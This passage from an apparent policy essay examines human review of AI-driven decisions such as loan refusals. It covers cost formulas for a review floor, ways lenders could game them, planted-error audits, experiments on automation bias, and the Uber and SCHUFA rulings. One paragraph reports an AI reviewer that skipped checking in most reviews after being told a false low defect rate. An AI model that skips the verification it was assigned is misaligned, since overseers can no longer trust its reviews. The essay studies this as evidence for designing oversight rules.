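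A fall in the catch rate also lowers the weighted benefit, but it is much worse for applicants. Suppose the error rate stays at 1%, but overworked reviewers catch only 10% of errors. The weighted benefit falls to £1.50, which is again less than £4, so the lender may stop reviewing. All 30 wrong refusals then stand. A lender could exploit this by making its reviews worse and then dropping them on the grounds that they achieve so little.

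If reviews got worse because they were shortened, the lender could escape the floor only by cheating, combining the catch rate of a rushed review with the cost of a careful one. A 60-second review costs £0.60 rather than £4, so its £1.50 benefit still justifies it. A full review would add £4.50 of weighted benefit for another £3.40, so the floor would require the full review. A regulator can prevent the cheating by requiring the catch rate and the cost to describe the same kind of review. Degradation is harder to spot if the time per file stays the same but reviewers work longer shifts or see less of the file. The regulator would then have to ask what properly equipped reviewers could catch.

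The error rate is even easier to get wrong. A lender might measure it by how often reviewers overturn refusals. If 1% of refusals are wrong and reviewers catch 40% of those, they overturn 0.4%. A lender that treats 0.4% as the error rate calculates a weighted benefit of £2.40 and stops reviewing. If reviewers catch only 10%, the apparent error rate is 0.1% and the calculated benefit is £0.15, so a lender whose reviewers miss more errors sees less reason to improve its review.

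Having experienced underwriters decide a sample of refusals from scratch avoids that mistake, but the error rate they find will vary from sample to sample. In this example, review is compulsory at error rates of about 0.67% or more. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 refusals will contain six or fewer errors about one time in eight, and the lender will appear to be below the threshold. If the lender draws five samples and reports the most favourable, it has about an even chance of avoiding compulsory review. The burden of proof helps only if the regulator chooses the sample, or at least sees every sample the lender draws.

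Average error rates can also miss rare failures that affect many people at once. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 0.3% of the middle group in a normal month. Each month there is also a 2% chance that a supplier changes the format of its payroll data and the system reads some salaries as zero, so that it wrongly refuses 30%. The long-run error rate is about 0.9%, high enough to require review. But more than three-quarters of years contain no such month, and in those years the lender will measure 0.3% and conclude that it can stop reviewing. Using a second AI as the reviewer may not solve this. Bauer cites Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models both made a mistake on one task, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

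### Rivals at home and abroad

Competition increases the reward for token review. Suppose the lender makes 10,000 loans a year and refuses 10,000 applicants. It switches to five-second glances, cuts the price of each loan by £2, and attracts another 2,000 borrowers, each worth £30 in profit. It saves £39,500 on reviews, gives up £20,000 on its existing loans, and gains £60,000 on the new ones. It is £79,500 better off, so the expected fine must be about twice as high to deter it. If its rivals copy it, the extra borrowers go back to them and every lender is left with token review.

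*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a similar problem in which firms replace workers who are also their customers. Each firm keeps all the savings from automating but bears only a share of the lost demand. In the model, every firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms collectively, and the gap grows with the number of competitors. Public trust in online lending could work the same way. If each unreviewed refusal did £10 of damage to trust and all lenders shared the loss equally, a monopolist would keep its reviewers, because £10 is more than the £3.95 it would save by dropping review. With five lenders, each would bear only £2 of the damage and would drop review. This is only an analogy, since the paper's result concerns consumer spending, not the quality of decisions, but it suggests that voluntary promises to keep reviewers will not last. No such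 agreement among firms holds in the model, and of the six policies evaluated, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. A legal duty with a high enough expected fine would work much like that tax.

If one rule covers every lender in a market and is enforced equally, they all pay for review and can pass much of the cost on to borrowers. Foreign competition changes this only if the foreign lender escapes the rule. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it, so a lender can't escape the duty just by moving its headquarters. Enforcement may still be unequal. If the fine is £500,000 and a domestic lender has a 10% chance of being caught, it expects to lose £50,000 by skipping review, so it reviews. A foreign rival under the same law with a 1% chance of being caught expects to lose £5,000, so it doesn't.

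A review floor creates less of this pressure than a mandate to review everyone. In the earlier example, the floor required reviews of 4,000 out of 10,000 refusals, at a cost of £16,000 instead of £40,000. A domestic lender would be at a disadvantage of £1.60 per refusal instead of £4, and would have less reason to lobby for repeal. But it might lobby to weaken the floor. Reducing the disproportion factor from 3 to 1 would cut reviews from 4,000 to 1,000, and few people outside the industry would notice. The lender could also argue that business lost to foreign rivals is part of the cost of review. HSE does not let employers argue that they cannot afford a precaution, and a lending regulator would need a similar rule.

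Companies have an interest in exaggerating the threat from abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. It disputes the wider case for sacrificing safety rules to speed, and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. The arbitrage argument is weaker for lenders than for AI developers, because lenders need borrowers, and usually a licence, in the country whose rules they want to avoid. It is stronger for work that a company can do anywhere, such as content moderation. Large companies sometimes apply the strictest market's rules everywhere because one process is simpler than several, which legal scholars call the Brussels effect. That seems less likely for human review, because each additional customer adds about the same review cost.

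### Combining a sample, planted errors and time limits

Several additions to the two basic rules would address particular weaknesses, and the simplest is a fixed minimum sample. The lender would have to review, say, 50 randomly chosen refusals a month from any group that the floor leaves out, however accurate its system appeared. In the payroll example, 30% of refusals are wrong during a failure and reviewers catch 40% of those, so they would overturn about six of the 50. In a normal month they would usually overturn none. The lender refuses about 250 people in this group each month, so a failure lasting the whole month would wrongly refuse 75. If the sample allowed the lender to stop the failure after half the month, it would spare about 38 people a loss of £500 each, or nearly £19,000 in total. Even with only a 2% chance of failure, that is worth about £375 a month, more than the £200 the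 sample costs.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that AI systems are often too vast for people to evaluate every outcome, so oversight has to use representative samples. There is also a case for a minimum based on skill. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) finds that as AI failures become rarer, people need to do a larger share of the work to stay competent. A review floor instead gives them less practice as the system improves.

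Regulators can use planted errors to test reviewers' effort, which is difficult to observe directly. If the regulator adds 100 fictional wrong refusals to each lender's queue every year, careful reviewers will usually catch between 30 and 50, while reviewers who only glance will catch almost none. The regulator is then nearly certain to detect token review, and the fine needed to deter it falls from £395,000 to a little over £39,500. The test, which must also include correct refusals, gives the regulator a catch rate for the floor that does not come from the lender.

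Planted errors can also motivate reviewers. Yin and colleagues propose paying a reviewer a bonus for each planted error she corrects. Her effort then depends on the bonus and how often planted errors appear, not on the AI's own error rate. If 1% of files contain a planted error, a £250 bonus is enough to justify £1 of effort per file, and it costs the employer an average of £1 per file however accurate the system becomes. They suggest altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes, since reviewers should find these errors hard to spot without doing the check. However, lenders have few confirmed mistakes to reuse, and altered files may look artificial. Yin and colleagues tested the method on survey and protein data and assumed human behaviour rather than observing it, so how underwriters would respond is still unknown.

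Someone other than the lender should plant the errors, because a lender could choose easy ones. An insurer might do it, but only if it had a reason to audit the lender. Bauer argues in *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) that insurance makes a firm's promise of competent human backup more credible only to the extent that the insurer audits the firm.

If the law requires reviews to average at least 400 seconds per file, the lender has to pay for that time anyway and gains nothing by telling underwriters to rush. Underwriters can still leave a file open and look at their phones, so this requirement works best alongside planted errors. An average is better than a minimum for each file because some files are simple. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the median review time with the time available and monitoring queue length.

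A combined rule might cost less than universal review. In the example with 10,000 refusals, the floor covers 4,000 files. The lender could add a 2% sample of the other 6,000 (120 files), reviews for the 3% of those 6,000 applicants who ask (180 files), and 100 planted errors. Reviewing these 4,400 files at £4 each, plus an average bonus of £1 per file, would cost £22,000. Careful review of every refusal with the same bonus would cost about £50,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends varying oversight by stakes, with people approving individual decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people, and lighter monitoring elsewhere.

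The right to ask would protect applicants whose group the floor leaves out, and a lender could not remove the sample by reporting a lower error rate. But the regulator would have to write convincing test files, keep them secret and run them at every lender each year. If it lacked the staff, lenders would soon learn that nobody was planting errors, and the £3.95 saving would be as attractive as before.

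## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

The 40% catch rate in the earlier examples was invented, and real catch rates vary too much between tasks for any one figure to replace it. In several experiments, people made better decisions with a system's advice than without it, but worse decisions than the system made alone. A rule that requires a person to review every decision can therefore add errors as well as remove them.

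### Green's case against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others required that officials be free to override the algorithm, or that their oversight be "meaningful".

Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require, because they accept bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often make the opposite mistake, detaining defendants whom an algorithm recommends releasing. Green thinks the difficulty is inherent in the task, because governments adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

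Green also argues that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets the people who chose them blame the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it, testing laypeople first and then practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses. He would allow mostly automated decisions where little discretion is needed and the algorithm is reliable, and he warns that too much human involvement could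 make these decisions worse.

People may be better at catching errors than Green suggests. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. The three that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias also used experts on familiar tasks. This is a fair criticism of the laboratory evidence, though the London police and the American judges were professionals doing their own jobs.

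Another difficulty is that Green's proposal is designed for public agencies. A private lender has no city council to approve its scoring system, and an approval could soon be out of date if the lender updated the system every few months. But regulators could still demand evidence under either kind of rule. A regulator enforcing a rights-based mandate could refuse to call review meaningful until the lender had shown that its reviewers catch errors, and one enforcing a review floor could require the lender to measure its catch rate in a test instead of assuming one. Green puts the burden of proof on the agency, as British safety law puts it on the employer.

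### Professionals overseeing a biased system

The experiment closest to the lender's situation comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Beforehand, 528 members of the public had added numbers under a time limit and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

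Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those advised by the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals any less likely to follow the generic system than the fair one. Professionals who decided alone had favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce nationality bias.

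The professionals took little notice of either system, so this was not simple automation bias. Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. If a lender's underwriters behaved like this, its records would show many overrides and its review process would look healthy, but the system's bias would still affect who got loans. An override rate well above zero is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are catching the errors that matter.

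The professionals also had a financial reason not to correct for the discrimination. The generic models were right about 92% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, so anyone who did would probably have earned less. In interviews afterwards, participants described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Underwriters are often in the same position. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

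Choosing between strangers twelve times is very different from assessing a credit file, but the result is a problem for a mandate. A trained person with full authority made every decision, using all the information the system had. That would satisfy much of the regulators' test for meaningful involvement, yet it did not stop the discrimination. Under a floor, the catch rate for this kind of error would be close to zero, so the formula would give the lender little reason to pay for case-by-case review. The lender would have to fix the system instead, which also fits HSE's preference for removing hazards at the source.

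### Better systems and less attentive reviewers

Athey and colleagues predicted from their model that people would make less effort as the AI improved. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew how accurate theirs was. The correct answers were known because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics.

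Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system, and their assessments were less accurate. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence, not on the simple measure of right and wrong decisions. Most of the weaker system's advantage came from more experienced recruiters. Mollick, who writes popular books on AI, overstates the finding when he says that recruiters with the better system did worse than those with "no AI at all". In the paper, recruiters with either system did better than those without one.

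*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) reports a larger test. It asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements were true, aided by an AI's estimate of the probability. People spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as uncertain. Unlike in Dell'Acqua's experiment, this loss of effort was too small to make hiding the AI's estimate worthwhile.

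The bigger problem was overconfidence. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to agree with it, but they put too much weight on their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. But when the AI put the odds at 50:50, people were right 62% of the time.

A second stage, with new participants, compared several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
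|---|---|
| A person every time, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| A person every time, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI every time | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, a person (with the AI's estimate) when it is not | 74.9% |

Requiring a person to decide every case would therefore have added 260 errors per 10,000 statements, compared with giving people only the doubtful ones. This is the clearest experimental support for a floor over a universal mandate, but the benefit depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues could check the AI's estimates against a database of statements already labelled true or false, whereas a lender has no such database for applicants it refused.

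A system's average error rate is not enough to determine how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system was better at flagging its doubtful answers. A regulator that set the minimum level of review from average error rates would require about the same amount for both systems.

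Advice can also mislead someone who would have been right alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Skill Tagging Speed but Degrades Accuracy* (2024), people who used AI to label educational material by skill saved almost half their time, but they were less accurate than people working alone, though more accurate than the AI alone. A lender that bought a poor scoring system could likewise make good underwriters less accurate, even if they still read every file.

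A meta-analysis suggests these are not isolated results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved performance where people were better than the AI and reduced it where the AI was better. The studies date from before mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks.

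### What helps reviewers

Explaining a system's reasoning has done little to help reviewers catch its errors. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals saw how each characteristic had affected the system's grade and still followed the discriminatory system. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people received an explanation and several rounds of practice but still did not learn to disregard poor recommendations.

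Training has a somewhat better record. It reduces some forms of automation bias, but Green reports that it does not eliminate them. This is a problem for the AI Act, which requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act puts this duty on the provider, although some causes of the bias lie in the deployer's organisation. For example, a lender could train its underwriters about automation bias every year but give them only forty seconds to review each file.

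More time helps only if reviewers spend it on checks that can reveal the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a study of 36 people overseeing an AI that wrote software. They ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed hidden defects, so they missed the defects and were still confident. An underwriter could likewise spend six minutes confirming that the figures in a file add up when the error is in the payslip. The minimum review times discussed earlier would not prevent this.

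Asking reviewers to decide before they see the system's answer is more promising, and Green cites experiments in which it improved results. But even with this approach, most people still do worse than a strong system. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers answered first and then saw advice from an AI that was 85% accurate. Every worker improved, but only 24.7% then matched or beat the AI.

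That experiment also tested a kind of accountability. When a human resources specialist could see how much workers relied on the AI, the share who matched or beat it fell to 18.5%. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) similarly found that people worried about their image rejected advice they knew to be 85% accurate in favour of their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time. This matters for mandates because some official guidance warns that a reviewer who agrees with the system too often may not count as meaningfully involved. An underwriter who knows that someone is counting her overrides has a reason to overturn a few sound refusals. Regulators would do better to judge reviewers on whether their overrides were right.

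*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that paying people a bonus for accuracy made little difference. Without AI help, people were right 68.9% of the time with a bonus and 67.3% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. When they had AI help, the bonus did not significantly reduce their over-reliance on it. Yin and colleagues propose paying for each planted error found, not for overall accuracy, so this result doesn't refute their scheme, but it is a reason to test the scheme on real reviewers before writing it into a rule.

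*Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted errors can overstate how many natural errors a reviewer would find, and that people searching for something are worse at spotting it when it is rare. If 1% of refusals are wrong and the regulator plants errors in another 5% of files, underwriters will encounter errors six times as often and will probably stay more alert. That is good for applicants, but the measured catch rate will apply only while the planting continues. It should not be used to justify review under a floor at a lender where the planting has stopped.

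Reviewers' beliefs about the system may matter as much. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer was told that 3% of drafts were defective when the true figure was 30%, and it skipped checking altogether in 29 of 40 reviews. It never skipped checking when given the true figure. An AI reviewer is only a rough guide to how people would behave, but a lender that boasts to its underwriters about its system's accuracy risks discouraging them from checking.

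The most encouraging result comes from a tool that helps people check evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant, often someone with an unpaid debt, does not respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked whether each claim met the legal requirements, using an AI assistant that supplied citations. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, the time they spent on each requirement fell by more than a quarter, and they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed.

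Tools like this would increase the review that a floor requires. In the earlier example, review became compulsory when at least 0.67% of refusals in a group were wrong. If an assistant raised the catch rate from 40% to 50% and cut the cost of a review from £4 to £3, the threshold would fall to 0.4%. A lender trying to minimise review would therefore have a reason not to buy such an assistant, unless the regulator treated these tools as relevant good practice.

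### When the system is better than the reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues note that many predictive AI tools now match or outperform people. Suppose a physician has to review the diagnoses of a system that is right in 80% of hard cases, while the physician working alone would be right in 40%. Both figures are invented.

The system will be wrong in 20 of every 100 cases. If the physician's mistakes are independent of the system's, she will know the right answer in eight of those 20 cases but reach a wrong diagnosis in 48 of the 80 that the system gets right. To be useful, she has to tell the eight from the 48. She may have fewer than eight to find, since the cases the system gets wrong are probably hard for physicians too.

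A lender faces a milder version of this as its system improves. Suppose 1% of 1,000 refusals are wrong, each wrong refusal does £500 of harm, and reviewers catch 40% of them. Review then prevents £2,000 of harm. If reviewers also overturn 1% of the correct refusals, and each mistaken override does £100 of harm, they cause about £1,000 of harm, which leaves a net benefit of about £1,000 before staff time. If the system's error rate falls to 0.3%, the same reviewers prevent only £600 of harm and still cause about £1,000. A mandate would require review at either error rate. The floor formula has to include mistaken overrides, or it will also keep requiring review that does more harm than good.

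Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen in their task if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced the 2024 model they used. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving them all to the AI.

Reviewers can still be useful by adding information that the system lacks. An underwriter who predicts repayment less accurately than the system, for example, can learn something from the applicant or an employer that is not in the file. The experiments above hardly test this, because their reviewers mostly saw the same facts as the system and could not speak to the applicant. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against having someone approve every file without speaking to the applicant than against a right to contest a decision.

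People may also value review for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, connects review with accountability and empathy. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which job applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the organisation if a human manager also reviewed the rejection. This is some evidence for the dignity term, which is hard to quantify in the floor formula. It also supports Green's second charge, because an employer could gain the same goodwill from a review that changed nothing, as long as applicants didn't know how little the manager did.

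### An hour in an experiment, years in a job

Most of these experiments were short. Dell'Acqua hired recruiters for an hour, and the median participant in the first stage of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment finished in 44 minutes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that the research relies mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and no longer reflects how people oversee systems at work.

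These experiments are artificial in some ways that probably make reviewers look worse than they are. Online workers have little reason to care about a stranger's statement or résumé, whereas an underwriter may know the local employers and have learned over the years which kinds of income the system misreads. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the system had been right. A lender could give its reviewers some feedback, at least on the loans it approved.

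Other features of the experiments make reviewers look better. Dell'Acqua's weaker system was wrong about a quarter of the time, so recruiters who paid attention soon found mistakes. An underwriter who sees one wrong refusal in 100 might read files for a whole morning without finding any. Participants also knew they were being studied, and they had no quota of 300 files a day or manager who disliked delays. Dell'Acqua's recruiters sped up in the second half of the task without becoming less accurate, but a change over minutes is little evidence of how reviewers perform in their fourth year in the same job.

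Longer tests of reviewers at work would be more informative, but they are expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that such tests need specialist staff, may not carry over between settings, and might have to be repeated whenever the system or the reviewers change. It also warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. Large lenders could share the cost of testing through a trade body or a regulator. A small lender with two underwriters could not produce a reliable catch rate, so a floor would have to let it use a figure from similar firms. That figure would not show whether its own underwriters were paying attention.

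## Enforcement cases and what they reveal about token review

Court judgments and regulators' decisions show how companies set up human review when the law requires it and every review costs them money. The fullest record concerns Uber, which has lost twice in the Netherlands. In one case, a court found that Uber had not shown that its staff's review of dismissals was much more than symbolic. In the other, the regulator found that nobody had reviewed certain decisions and fined Uber €824,990,000, far more than the first case cost it.

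### Uber's risk team in Kraków

Uber uses software to look for signs of fraud in drivers' trips. In October 2020 a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), challenged the dismissal of three drivers from Britain and one from Portugal, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber replied that it had deactivated the drivers only "after manual reviews by our specialist team", as HRreview reported in *Uber taken to court after firing drivers using automated algorithms*.

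In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account that an "Operational Risk team" made the final decision, because the drivers had not contested it. Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven, as Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments*. The court therefore held that the decisions were not solely automated and that the drivers had no right to learn how the algorithm worked. In a separate claim, the court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers in a default judgment, after Uber did not appear. Uber complained that this judgment was "automatic and not considered", according to IAPP.

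The four drivers appealed. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that two members of the risk team had made each final decision, and that internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's findings for facts that confirmed or ruled out fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that in April 2023 the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber said it had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this.

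The court also noted that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers, says in its statement *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) that the employees worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown their part was "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples of, or figures on, drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and before it decided whether to make the block permanent.

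On paper, Uber's procedure met much of the regulators' test for meaningful review, since two people looked at each case under instructions to consider other evidence. Uber lost because it had no proof that they had done so. The drivers could hardly have known what happened in an office in Kraków, so if they had needed to prove that the review was token, it would have been almost impossible to challenge. The court's approach is close to the British safety rule that puts the burden of proof on the employer. Its treatment of the fourth driver is less convincing, since a company can hold an interview after it has already decided.

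The court ordered Uber to explain the three dismissals. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court found a complete refusal disproportionate. Six months later the District Court held that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that Uber would owe a further €4,000 for each day of delay.

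The appeal court also limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, as Metikoš (2023) points out in the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. This helps companies with nominal reviewers, because a company that can make its reviewers' involvement plausible, as Uber did for the fourth driver, need not give the explanation that might show the review was token. Metikoš prefers the view of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

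### The €825 million fine

The second case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026, it announced the fine for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

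The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as appearing to take detours to increase the fare. It had also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority considered these automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention", and found that they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn anything through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

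Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" does so, which would concede that it once did, but this may be loose paraphrase. Uber also says that the authority examined policies the company dropped years ago, and that drivers now get human reviews and a chance to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The regulators agree that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and there was no final judgment as of October 2026 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful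 automated decision-making*).

Nobody outside Uber seems to know how many drivers it suspended in this way. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the authority has published no total. The figure of 171 covers only the drivers who complained. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 and cites this as a reason the fine is disproportionate. But that figure covers a single year and excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, who may be a much larger group.

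Uber's figure suggests that the cost of reviewers was not the main obstacle, at least for low ratings. If a reviewer costs €30 an hour and spends half an hour on each case, reviewing 126 deactivations costs €1,890. Fraud suspensions are different because there are probably many more of them, and a driver who is cheating can continue until someone looks at the case.

A review floor might well have required people to check the fraud suspensions too. Suppose that a suspension costs a driver €200 in lost earnings, 10% of suspensions are wrong, and a ten-minute check costing €5 would prevent half of the wrong ones. Each check would then save drivers €10 on average, so Uber would have to carry it out even without a disproportion factor. If only 2% are wrong, the check would save €2, and whether Uber must carry it out depends on the factor. These figures are invented, and a regulator enforcing a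 floor would have to get the real ones from Uber or make Uber prove them. Under Article 22, the Dutch authority had to show only that nobody had reviewed the decisions and that they mattered to drivers, so it did not need an error rate.

### Six years from complaint to penalty

The fine came six years after the complaint and eight years after the earliest conduct. Even the latest violations were more than three and a half years old. Uber had already changed its practice, so the fine cannot have caused the change, although the investigation or the drivers' lawsuit may have.

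The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover in 2025, not when it suspended the drivers. Rijo puts the fine at about 1.85% of that turnover, which was roughly €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4%. Delay usually makes a penalty less of a deterrent, but under this method a company that grows quickly during an investigation faces a larger fine than it would have at the start.

Uber may not pay the full amount. Rijo cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. Fines are also rare in the Netherlands, where the authority imposed them in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. Many of those cases were presumably minor, but a company would still have reason to think a fine unlikely.

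The two Uber cases also suggest that a nominal reviewer reduces a company's exposure. The drivers who challenged token review had to litigate for more than two years to get an order for information. The sums in the two cases are not directly comparable, because one was a private claim and the other a regulator's investigation. Still, a regulator can much more easily show that no person took part than that two employees took part but did nothing useful.

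### Decisions too small to review

The 2023 appeal judgments, which also covered the ride-hailing company Ola, dealt with much more than dismissals. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers among the processes the court treated as automated decisions. A single fare has little effect on a driver, but the court reasoned that the pricing system applies to every passenger and so determines what a driver can earn.

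The foundation WIE International is now using this reasoning in a collective action against Uber. It argues in an extract from its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that Uber unlawfully automates both drivers' pay and the allocation of rides. A preliminary estimate it commissioned from the economic consultancy Oxera found that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset had come to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are a claimant's figures, and no court has ruled on them.

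If the foundation wins, adding reviewers would be a poor way to comply. Suppose a platform arranges a million rides a day and a person spends one minute checking each fare. That would take nearly 16,700 hours a day, or about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts, and passengers would have to wait for each check. Reviewers would almost certainly end up clicking "approve" every second or two. Auditing the pricing system and letting drivers contest a month's earnings would make more sense, and is closer to how a review floor would divide the work. An Article 22 exception might also allow this approach, but the foundation argues that none applies.

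### When the score is the decision

A lender can try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the decision with a credit agency. The agency calculates a score but says that it decides nothing, and the lender says that its decision is not solely automated because an employee refuses the loan. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, the main German credit agency, how it had scored her, and SCHUFA argued that it had not made the decision.

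The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the ruling as holding that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. A credit agency in this position must itself comply with Article 22, including its rules on human intervention.

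The Court did not specify how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A lender that refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants who score below the usual cutoff clearly does, while one that reads their bank statements and refuses 700 probably does not. The case did not involve a lender's own scoring model, but the same reasoning could apply to one, which would make it harder to escape Article 22 by adding an underwriter who nearly always agrees with the model. The protection also has a practical gap, because an employee of the credit agency can correct a score but cannot approve the loan.

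To contest a score, an applicant needs to know what produced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must put the claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. Handing over a formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. If a lender told an applicant that she would have passed with a salary of €2,400 instead of zero, she would know that the system had misread her payslip.

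Until recently, many scholars doubted that courts would enforce such rights. Gellert and colleagues expected them to "remain a dead letter" and held that view until 2021, when the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain how it automatically deducted money from drivers for rides it considered invalid.

### Doctors who sign denials

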